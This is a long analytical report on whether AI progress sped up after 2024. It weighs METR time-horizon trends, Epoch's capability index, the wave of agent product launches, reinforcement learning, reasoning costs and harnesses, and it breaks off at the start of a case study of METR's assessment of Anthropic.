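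The 89-day figure deserves more caution. It uses the shortest window and the fewest models, and it starts during the slow stretch that followed GPT-4. It also depends most on long time horizons, where METR has few tasks. The windows are easy to mix up. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that argued for a bend, gives the two faster doubling times as about four months for 2024–25 and about three months for 2025 alone. A reader who combined its labels with METR's would get the timing of the speedup wrong by a year.

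The spacing of the tasks can also change where progress seems to speed up. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. Their statistical models predicted results held back from the fitting better than the baseline did.

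The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that equal multiples always mean equal improvement, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

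This affects how we date the change of pace, because frontier models were in that easy stretch for almost exactly the disputed period. GPT-4 entered it in 2023 with a horizon of 4 or 5 minutes, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the end of it in October 2024 with about 30. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the growth in between took little real improvement, and the doublings since then have taken more. Measuring progress by difficulty would then show a deeper lull after GPT-4 and a sharper speedup from late 2024 than METR's chart does. But the easy stretch may be peculiar to the tasks METR included.

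### Exponential or faster

If the slope changed once, time horizons would double every seven months up to some date and, say, every four months after that. If growth kept accelerating, each doubling would take less time than the one before. Both would look like a surge today, but they lead to very different forecasts.

The available data don't show which growth curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, fitted four curves to the newer METR data with a method that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. All four fitted about equally well. Assuming ordinary exponential growth, the post estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The table shows the average date at which each curve reaches two very long horizons.

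| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Flexible power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Steadily accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. It fits the existing data about as well as the others, so the data don't rule out a coming slowdown. The post also includes a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date, but the data didn't move the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption.

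The main fits leave out models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them creates a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The post says a curve with a breakpoint around the time of o1 looks like a better match, but it didn't test one. A commenter replied that none of the more exotic curves would fit the whole record since 2019, and guessed that steady exponential growth or something slightly faster would fit best. The published intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

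Other writers agree that the evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is limited. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's measure is too pessimistic in other ways, but concedes that METR's series doesn't yet support such growth very well. METR (2026) sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since a system that could do everything people can would have no limit on its time horizon. But it says there is little data on how this would happen.

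Forecasts nevertheless depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or faster. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examines the AI Futures group's forecasting model, which has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. At 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Changing the setting from its default of 0.92 to 1 delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 until after 2045. No analysis of past time horizons can currently distinguish those two values, so confident predictions based on either one rest mostly on judgement.

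### Did the pace change again in late 2025?

The most recent version of the claim, that AI progress surged around December 2025, needs a second change of pace after the one in 2024. The ECI shows no sign of it. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each of the four records set in that second period was within 2 points of the line that Epoch AI fitted through all the reasoning models. Six months of data can't rule out a modest acceleration, but they do rule out a doubling of the pace, which would have added about 7 extra points by June.

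Time horizons are harder to interpret because the newest models are close to the limit of METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap in February 2026 on the usual measure, the 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that its 80% horizon was almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One described the 80% series as flat after GPT-4, then steep, then back to its earlier slope after o3. Another said that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. The 80% horizon is shorter, so more of METR's tasks are close to it, which makes it more trustworthy than the 50% horizon for the newest models.

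If the faster pace is temporary, it will eventually look more like a large jump than a new slope. In an example from *METR Time Horizons*, two years of doubling every three and a half months, followed by a return to the old seven months, would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. AI would then stay two years ahead of that trend. The post forecast such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no sign of it by June 2026.

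## What the rapid release of agentic products shows

Many people date the surge to around December 2025, although the ECI shows no change of pace then. For Karpathy and others, the big change was that they could give whole jobs to a software agent. Over the following months, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also launched agents for office work. How much evidence these launches provide of faster progress depends on what each product added to existing models and why the launches came so close together.

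### From programming to office work

The first of these agents were for programmers. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, alongside its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the agent could edit code, run tests and send the changes to GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. In early tests, it completed in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI's Codex followed in May. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that runs on remote computers and works on several tasks at once, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Each task usually takes it 1 to 30 minutes. In November, Google (2025) introduced Antigravity, whose agents plan a programming task, carry it out and check the result.

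OpenAI released ChatGPT agent for a wider public in July 2025. It combined two earlier products, Operator (which could click and type on websites) and deep research (which wrote reports). *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, or to analyse three competitors and make slides about them. Claude Cowork followed in January 2026. Users give it access to a folder, and in the examples from Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) it sorts their downloads, turns screenshots into a list of expenses or drafts a report from scattered notes.

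The other companies then offered similar help inside their own office software. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works with a customer's email, calendar and files. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* gives examples such as rearranging a crowded week of meetings and researching a company. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team could share for recurring work such as reports. In May, Kim's *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (2026) announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs around the clock and takes instructions by email. ChatGPT Work followed in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes giving it a project that takes hours, such as turning customer research into a campaign brief and then into marketing material for several countries.

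| Product | Launch | Model | Earlier product behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same day | None named |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 | codex-1, a version of o3 | None named |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | A new model with no name of its own | Operator and deep research |
| Antigravity | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3, released the same day | None named |
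| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026 | Existing Claude models | Claude Code, nearly 11 months old |
| Copilot Cowork | 9 March 2026 | Claude models | Claude Cowork, 8 weeks old |
| Workspace agents | 22 April 2026 | OpenAI models | Codex, 11 months old |
| Gemini Spark | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 | Antigravity, 6 months old |
| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6, released the same day | Codex, nearly 14 months old |

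Each of the five launches in 2026 derives from one of three programming agents from 2025. For example, Google used Antigravity's harness for Spark, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*. So the table contains fewer separate advances than launches.

### How Anthropic built Claude Cowork

Cowork also became known for how quickly Anthropic made it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* cites two employees. Boris Cherny, who invented Claude Code, said the tool had generated "pretty much" all of Cowork's code. Felix Rieseberg, a product manager, said the app had come together in about a week and a half. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, attributes the timing claim to Cherny and describes the app as largely, rather than almost entirely, Claude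 Code's work. Anthropic's launch post makes neither claim, so the only source for both is staff who have an interest in promoting the product.

Rieseberg added that the team had already built prototypes and had an extensive foundation in Claude Code, and that the first version still had rough edges. According to The Decoder, he was probably talking mainly about the front end, the part of an app that users see. If so, the team spent the week and a half on a new interface for an agent that Anthropic had been selling for most of a year. The Windows version came 29 days after the Mac one, though the team may have spent some of that time on other work.

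The share of code that AI wrote doesn't show how much human work it saved. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and test the app, and the reports don't give the team's size or an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. AI may well have saved a lot of time, but that would show only that Anthropic could turn a model into a product faster, not that models were improving faster.

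### Why the launches came so close together

Several causes could make launches bunch together, and they predict different gaps between a model's release and the product that uses it.

| Cause | Expected gap between model and product | Another sign |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes reliable enough for the job | Short, after the first model that is good enough | The product works badly with older models |
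| Software becomes cheaper to develop | Shrinks from one product to the next | Software with no AI in it also appears faster |
| Companies compete | Varies, because rivals influence the date | Similar products follow within weeks or months |
| A company repackages an existing model | Long | Expert users could already do the same work |
| A company opens access in stages | Short for the first users, long for the rest | One product has several launch dates |

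The evidence for repackaging is strong. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026), published the day Cowork came out, described Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Claude Code could already do almost anything that a computer can do through code or typed commands, if the user knew how to ask. Anthropic says it made Cowork because developers had quickly begun to use Claude Code for almost everything besides programming. People also used OpenAI's Codex for other work. By July 2026, more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over 1 million of them for work outside software development.

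Microsoft's version, Copilot Cowork, shows that a product can run on different companies' models. It first ran only on Anthropic's models, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, reports that some customers could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that Microsoft was planning a much cheaper model of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Cowork a type of "form factor" for agents. If customers switch to the cheaper model, Cowork could gain users even while the average model behind it gets weaker.

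Repackaging doesn't explain everything, because opinions of Claude Code itself had changed before Cowork existed. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) quoted users who thought that Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code already amounted to artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Transformer called this an overstatement that hinted at something real. Claude Code was ten months old by then, while Opus 4.5 had been out for only a few weeks. Anthropic had also improved the harness during those months, but the timing suggests that much of the change in opinion was due to the new model.

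Cowork launched about seven weeks after Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the new model being reliable enough for such a product when earlier models were not. As in the hypothetical example of the agent with 100-step jobs, a model could cross that threshold without any change in the pace of progress. Running Cowork on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would directly test whether the product needed a more reliable model. If the older model sorted files and drafted reports nearly as well, the launch would mostly be a repackaging of abilities that models already had.

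But companies don't always wait for high reliability. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent even though it scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing realistic spreadsheets, where people scored 71.3%. Tools can also improve a product's performance. The agent scored only 35.3% when it couldn't edit spreadsheet files directly.

A product can also become practical because a model gets cheaper to run. In The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies*, the analyst Max Weinbach said the smallest version of GPT-5.6 could do a task about as well as the largest at a fifth of the cost. At that lower cost, a company could offer an agent to many more people, even if the best model had not improved.

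Competition clearly had some influence. Willison had expected Google and OpenAI to copy Cowork, and both launched office agents within six months. In *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, Kahn (2026) describes Microsoft's launch as partly an attempt to calm investors who feared that AI would reduce sales of conventional software. In *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, Smith (2025) points out that Google released both products less than a week after an OpenAI release. A company can't train a major model or write a programming platform in a week, so a rival's launch can bring forward an announcement much more easily than it can lead to a new product.

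The gaps between model and product releases provide little evidence about whether cheaper software development played a part. Claude Code came out on the same day as its model in February 2025, and ChatGPT Work came out on the same day as its model in July 2026. Because the gap was already zero in February 2025, it could not have shrunk since then.

Releasing products in stages makes a few products look like many. Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its most expensive plans on 12 January, to those on its $20 plan on 16 January, to business customers on 23 January and to Windows users on 10 February. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March, let customers in a testing programme use it later that month and released it generally on 16 June. These two products, built on the same technology, had seven launch dates in about five months. Google also planned to release Spark in stages.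 Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) lists US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan first, then business customers, with a Mac version due later in the summer.

The rapid releases of early 2026 most likely came from companies repackaging programming agents that new models had recently made more dependable. Competition encouraged rivals to do so at about the same time, and opening access in stages multiplied the announcements. All of this could have happened even if the models had not begun improving faster.

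### More releases on the same slope

New models also arrive more often, which can add to the feeling of acceleration. GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, but between February 2024 and June 2026 a new model took the lead 17 times. The frontier rose by about 36 points in that time, so each new leader added roughly two points on average. The table shows how much each record would add for different gaps between records if the frontier rose at a constant 14 points a year.

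| Time between records | Gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14 points | 14 points |
| Six months | 7 points | 14 points |
| Seven weeks | 1.9 points | 14 points |
| Two weeks | 0.5 points | 14 points |

The last row has 26 times as many new leaders as the first, but the slope is the same. More competitors can make the lead change more often even if no company speeds up. Suppose three companies each set a record every 21 weeks, on evenly spaced dates. The lead then changes every seven weeks. If a fourth, equally strong company joins on the same schedule, the lead changes about every five weeks.

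More frequent releases give users a real but limited benefit. If companies improve their models continuously but release them once a year, the best available model is on average six months behind what they could offer. With a release every seven weeks, it is only about three and a half weeks behind. If models improve by 14 points a year, switching to the faster schedule would put users about six points ahead of where they would have been on the yearly one. Users would gain those points only once, as in a level jump.

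In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it released Mythos, which was strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says this "feels like an acceleration", but cites outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing ECI trend. Anthropic's own version of the index appeared to show about six months of progress in those two months. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which the outsiders had converted to Epoch's scale. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had accelerated. Later ECI records stayed close to the trend up to June.

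### What faster coding delivers

If AI makes programmers much more productive, companies could in principle launch more and better products even without better models. But the available studies suggest that much of the extra coding doesn't reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release.

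Some of the extra coding may have gone into making each release better. But writing code is only part of producing software, and AI may have done less to speed up deciding what to build, checking that it works and fixing it when it doesn't. People also have limited time to try new programs, which limits downloads. The lack of a matching rise is good evidence that more code doesn't automatically lead to more use, but only weak evidence about the quality of the new software.

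A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to a shared project. This is a large increase at an early stage of the work. But a pull request can contain anything from a spelling correction to a major feature, and a programmer can double the count by splitting one change into two. The number of changes that passed review and the number of users who noticed them would be better measures of the benefit.

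The companies' own examples are more dramatic. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work cut its finance team's month-end work from days to hours, and that its sales staff made a trial version of a customer's system within 24 hours instead of the usual weeks. These accounts may be accurate for those particular jobs, but OpenAI chose them for a launch announcement and didn't compare them with similar jobs done without the agent.

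### Why many people noticed late

In January 2025, Lovely wrote in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had "become invisible to most people". Turning chatbots into agents had become a core focus of the industry only in the previous year. At the end of 2025, Transformer made much the same observation about coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, could not use in practice. It also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI was finding better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Existing models were already good enough for requests such as film recommendations.

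Transformer's figures suggest fast but fairly steady progress over that year. The time horizon of the best model METR had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours and 53 minutes, which is about two doublings and not far from the long-run rate. So much of the improvement people noticed in early 2026 had been building up while they were using AI for things it could already do.

Prices further delayed the public's experience of AI progress. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, free users got it without extended thinking, the feature that made it a reasoning model. Few of ChatGPT's free users had used a reasoning model before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher on the ECI than the last version of GPT-4o, the model many of them knew. At 14 points a year, that is nearly a year and a half of frontier progress, which a free user could have experienced in a single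 day. The step was probably smaller in practice, because free accounts got only limited use of GPT-5's reasoning.

Agents for office work reached free users even later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent for paying customers, Cowork required a Claude subscription, and Spark began with subscribers to Google's top plan. Of the office agents in the table, ChatGPT Work was the first to include free accounts at launch, though only in the desktop app. ChatGPT Work came out a year after ChatGPT agent and 17 months after Claude Code.

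If late access explains most reports of a surge, people should date the surge to when they got the tools. Programmers should name an earlier date than office workers, and subscribers an earlier date than free users. Late access doesn't explain Karpathy's report well, because he was an expert who had been following coding agents before December 2025. A model that crossed a reliability threshold seems to better explain the change he noticed.

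## Explaining the faster pace since 2024

A known cause would make the speedup since 2024 easier to believe. Noise in the data can produce an apparent speedup, but it is unlikely to produce one that starts just when developers changed their methods and appears mainly on the tasks those methods should help. An explanation devised after seeing the chart adds little support, though, unless it also accounts for something besides the speedup. The cause also matters for forecasts, because some sources of progress run out sooner than others.

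| Candidate cause | How it raises scores | Expected shape | Another expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | The model learns more from more data | A steeper slope only if training runs start to grow faster | Gains on nearly every kind of task |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Training strengthens the methods that led to right answers | A steeper slope for as long as developers can afford to add more | The largest gains in mathematics and programming |
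| Long reasoning | The model works through more steps for each answer | A level jump, then a slope if spending per answer keeps growing | A higher cost per task |
| Better harnesses | The model gets tools, memory and repeated attempts | A jump with each new harness | Old models improve too |
| Aiming at what is measured | Developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain | A steeper slope on those benchmarks | Small gains on neglected tests |

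AI's own help with AI research is a further candidate, which takes data from inside a company to test.

### Larger training runs

Bigger training runs explain much of the progress up to GPT-4, but they don't explain the later speedup well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly three times as many as GPT-4, which is a much smaller increase than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet GPT-5 scores 24 ECI points higher than GPT-4.

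Other models from the summer of 2025 also show that the link between computation and scores had weakened. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used perhaps seven or eight times as much computation as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, scored over 14 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the computation. The estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but even an error that large wouldn't make size the main reason for the faster pace.

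### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a computer checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. Models trained this way also learn to use long reasoning well, so the two causes usually occur together.

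Pairs of closely related models show how much reasoning adds. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, 25 days later. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of 133.1 and R1 a score of 139.7, although R1 took only about 18% more total training computation. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Their scores were 5.7 points apart. Both gaps are close to the 4.7-point jump between Epoch's trend lines for reasoning models and other models, so that jump probably reflects a real change in the models.

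A constant gap of about six points would be only a one-time jump. For progress to stay faster, developers have to keep adding more reinforcement learning or more reasoning per answer. Ord tried to separate these two effects in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by comparing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. The newer model did only a little better at the same answer length. Most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times as long.

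Ord then used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare how much more reasoning and more reinforcement learning each raised scores. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a roughly similar rate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%.

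Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had started with so little of it. The next table sets the cost of pre-training, the initial training on text, at 100 units and repeatedly multiplies the amount of reinforcement learning by ten.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
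| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's figures, each step down the table improves the model about as much as tripling its reasoning. The first step raises the total by 9%, while the last multiplies it by nine. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year. If training keeps its share of that budget, the company could afford the step from 10 to 100 after about five months, the next step after another 15 months and the last after 19 more.

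Reinforcement learning should therefore steepen the slope for a while and then add less each year. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on this argument. In November 2025, Ord thought that xAI had already reached the third row, its main rivals were close, and one or two more affordable steps remained. The ECI kept rising at the same pace up to June 2026. That is consistent with his estimate, but also with better training methods having moved the limit.

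### Whether the change came too early for reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but the best single breakpoint for the ECI is in April, and Epoch's two trend lines meet in early February. Developers train a model for months before they release it, so whatever caused a change in April must have begun in 2023 or very early in 2024.

Models without long reasoning improved faster from April 2024 to February 2025. Their best ECI score rose at about 11 points a year, closer to the later rate of 14 than to their own average of 6. Some also did well on long software tasks. In the older METR data that Epoch AI published, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, released a month earlier, and 9 minutes for the November version of GPT-4o.

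Reinforcement learning may have come before long reasoning. If Anthropic was already training its models on programming tasks that a computer could check, the models would have become better at software work without writing long chains of steps. That fits Claude's results, but the evidence is circumstantial, and cleaner training data could have had the same effect. Training on people's ratings of answers is a poor explanation for the faster pace, because OpenAI had released a model trained that way, InstructGPT, in January 2022. Anthropic is also unlikely to have trained the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to copy a bigger unreleased model, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the training involved no larger or more expensive model.

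The early rise could be the frontier catching up after the slow year that followed GPT-4, which would not require a new cause. The lasting change in slope would then have come in September.

The date of the change is too uncertain to decide between these explanations. The interval for the ECI breakpoint is about 17 months wide, and a jump in September could have made the change look earlier than it was. In METR's time horizons, the change comes in October 2024, after the first reasoning models. If both dates were exact, a single cause would have had to affect general benchmarks half a year before software tasks, even though Claude had already improved at software by June.

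The timing is evidence against o1 having started the faster pace. Reinforcement learning could still be a cause, because developers could have used it before o1 without saying so. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning as one of three overlapping changes, along with more computation per answer and written reasoning.

### Higher scores at a higher cost

A chart of the best scores looks the same whether a higher score came at the old price or a higher one. Suppose a new model scores 70% where the old one scored 50%, but each task costs $20 instead of $1. Someone with a dollar to spend per task may have gained nothing, whereas every user would have gained if the score had risen at the old price.

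*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used (the word fragments that models read and write) by the lowest price available at the time. It then estimates how fast scores rose, first ignoring cost and then holding it fixed. The table converts these results into the yearly growth in the odds of a correct answer, for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

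| Benchmark | Yearly growth in odds, ignoring cost | At a fixed cost | Share of the pace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 3.7 times | 2.0 times | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 81% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 13.5 times | 9.0 times | 85% |

The last column compares the rates on the ECI's logistic scale. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on the science questions and a much smaller share in programming and mathematics. Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it improves a model without directly raising the cost of each answer.

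The figures for programming are weak because they come from only 13 price points. The result for science also depends on which models are included. Among the seven that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost did not change the pace, though seven is too few to show much.

A more important limit for explaining the surge is that the price data begin in April 2024, so they include no slow period for comparison. They show how much of the recent progress coincided with higher spending, but not how much of the speedup did.

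Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. At those rates, if the best result on a test costs $10 this year, the same result should cost $1 to $2 next year, and the new best result should cost $30 to $180.

### The dispute over whether the cost lasts

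Ord sees the rising cost as a lasting burden. A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over millions of users, but it pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. If reinforcement learning is running out of gains that take little compute, most further progress from adding compute has to come from longer reasoning, which Ord describes as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

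Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes how long the added expense lasts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and the cost had fallen by about two-thirds. At the fastest decline Epoch considers plausible, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

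Epoch also questions Ord's rates of return, which come from a few points on company charts. In published experiments, another training method had more than twice the slope of a common one, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. Doubling the slope would make reinforcement learning as productive as longer reasoning for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch's complaint that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis is weaker, because Ord found a later version of the chart whose relative values confirmed his reading.

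The two sides are partly answering different questions. Falling prices help people who want last year's abilities, while Ord's argument is mainly about the newest ones. If developers keep reaching the frontier by spending more per task, users of the best model will keep paying more, however cheap older abilities become. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts much the same split, with access to the frontier becoming more expensive and smaller models soon catching up. Epoch also concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones, so prices may be falling more slowly than they appear to be.

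Spending can also rise simply because the jobs are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same job. Suppose a person earns $60 an hour and a model does a one-hour job for $6. If the next model does an eight-hour job for $48, the cost has risen eightfold but is still a tenth of the human price, and developers could repeat that gain many times. If the eight-hour job costs $240 instead, the model's cost has risen to half the human price, and a second gain of that kind would make the model more expensive than the person.

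Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, since the charts in its post use invented data rather than measurements. According to a summary of another Ord essay in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, however, the cost of agents' tasks may be growing faster than the tasks' length, which would count against Redwood's view. Epoch AI objects that Ord's comparison included only models that were the best available at release, so it missed the later fall in prices.

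Higher spending explains part of the frontier's faster pace, but probably only a small part in mathematics and programming, where the speedup is clearest. Anyone who forecasts that the faster pace will continue still has to assume either that spending per task will keep rising or that cheaper methods will replace it.

### Harnesses and the choice of targets

Harnesses can't explain the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on tests that use no tools, but they may account for more of the later progress of agents. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much a harness alone can add. Each harness improvement is a one-off gain, but a company that made one every few months could appear to be on a steeper trend.

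A different sort of explanation is that developers apply their methods to the skills that benchmarks measure. This can produce real skill, and a company that trains its models on thousands of programming tasks will probably sell a better programming agent. But the average benchmark score will then exaggerate the improvement in everything else, and it may keep rising at the same rate only while the company focuses on those tasks.

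The WeirdML index, the one measure without a speedup, is the best available check on both. Models take that test without tools and in an unfamiliar format, so its result is equally consistent with better harnesses, chosen targets or reinforcement learning having caused the speedup elsewhere. A computer scores the WeirdML tasks automatically, so if the result holds up with more data, checkable answers alone aren't enough to speed up progress, and developers also have to train on similar tasks.

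### Work without clear answers

Much valuable work can't be checked automatically. A computer can run a program to test whether it fails, but it can't determine whether a business plan is wise or a report is worth reading. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches general habits, such as planning, noticing mistakes and trying another approach, then progress should also speed up on work that can't be checked this way. If it mostly teaches tricks that suit mathematics and code, the surge will be much narrower than the ECI suggests.

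Some evidence suggests that the gains have spread beyond tidy programming tasks. Models improved about as much on METR's messier short tasks as on its tidier ones, and many people use OpenAI's programming agent for work outside software, which would be unlikely if it were only good at coding. But every task in the METR study had a score, so the result may not hold for work that is hard to score, and an agent's popularity shows that it is useful, not how fast it is improving.

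On the other side, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI, which suggests that a high index score should not be read as competence at a job. The result is weaker evidence about pace, because a model can fall short of a standard while approaching it faster than before. The widening gap that Naam reported between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal data is more direct evidence about pace.

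Developers may also bring the gains to new fields by training models in them directly, even if skills learned in mathematics and coding don't carry over on their own. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into reinforcement learning outside those two fields. For example, a company could have experts write a checklist for a good legal memo and train a model against it. The model would then get better at what the checklist covers, so progress in each field would depend on how well someone can describe good work. The surge could therefore reach different occupations years apart, starting with those whose results are easiest to grade.

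## A worked case: the 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build the models. Public releases are poor evidence of it, because a company can use a model internally for months before outsiders see it, and outsiders rarely know how much computation or how many people went into it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, relied on the company's own records instead. It is the fullest test so far of whether AI progress sped up a second time, after the change of slope in 2024.

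### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Their list of what Anthropic gave them, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area of work, records of how efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

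METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR has some financial independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

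The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models the company never released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists one such model from 2022 and three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

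An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. Every model has to be dated the same way, because mixing launch dates with staff-access dates can change the slope. If an analyst dated the older models by public launch, two months after staff got them, and the newest by staff access, the newest would appear two months too early relative to the others, and the line would look too steep.

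### How much faster

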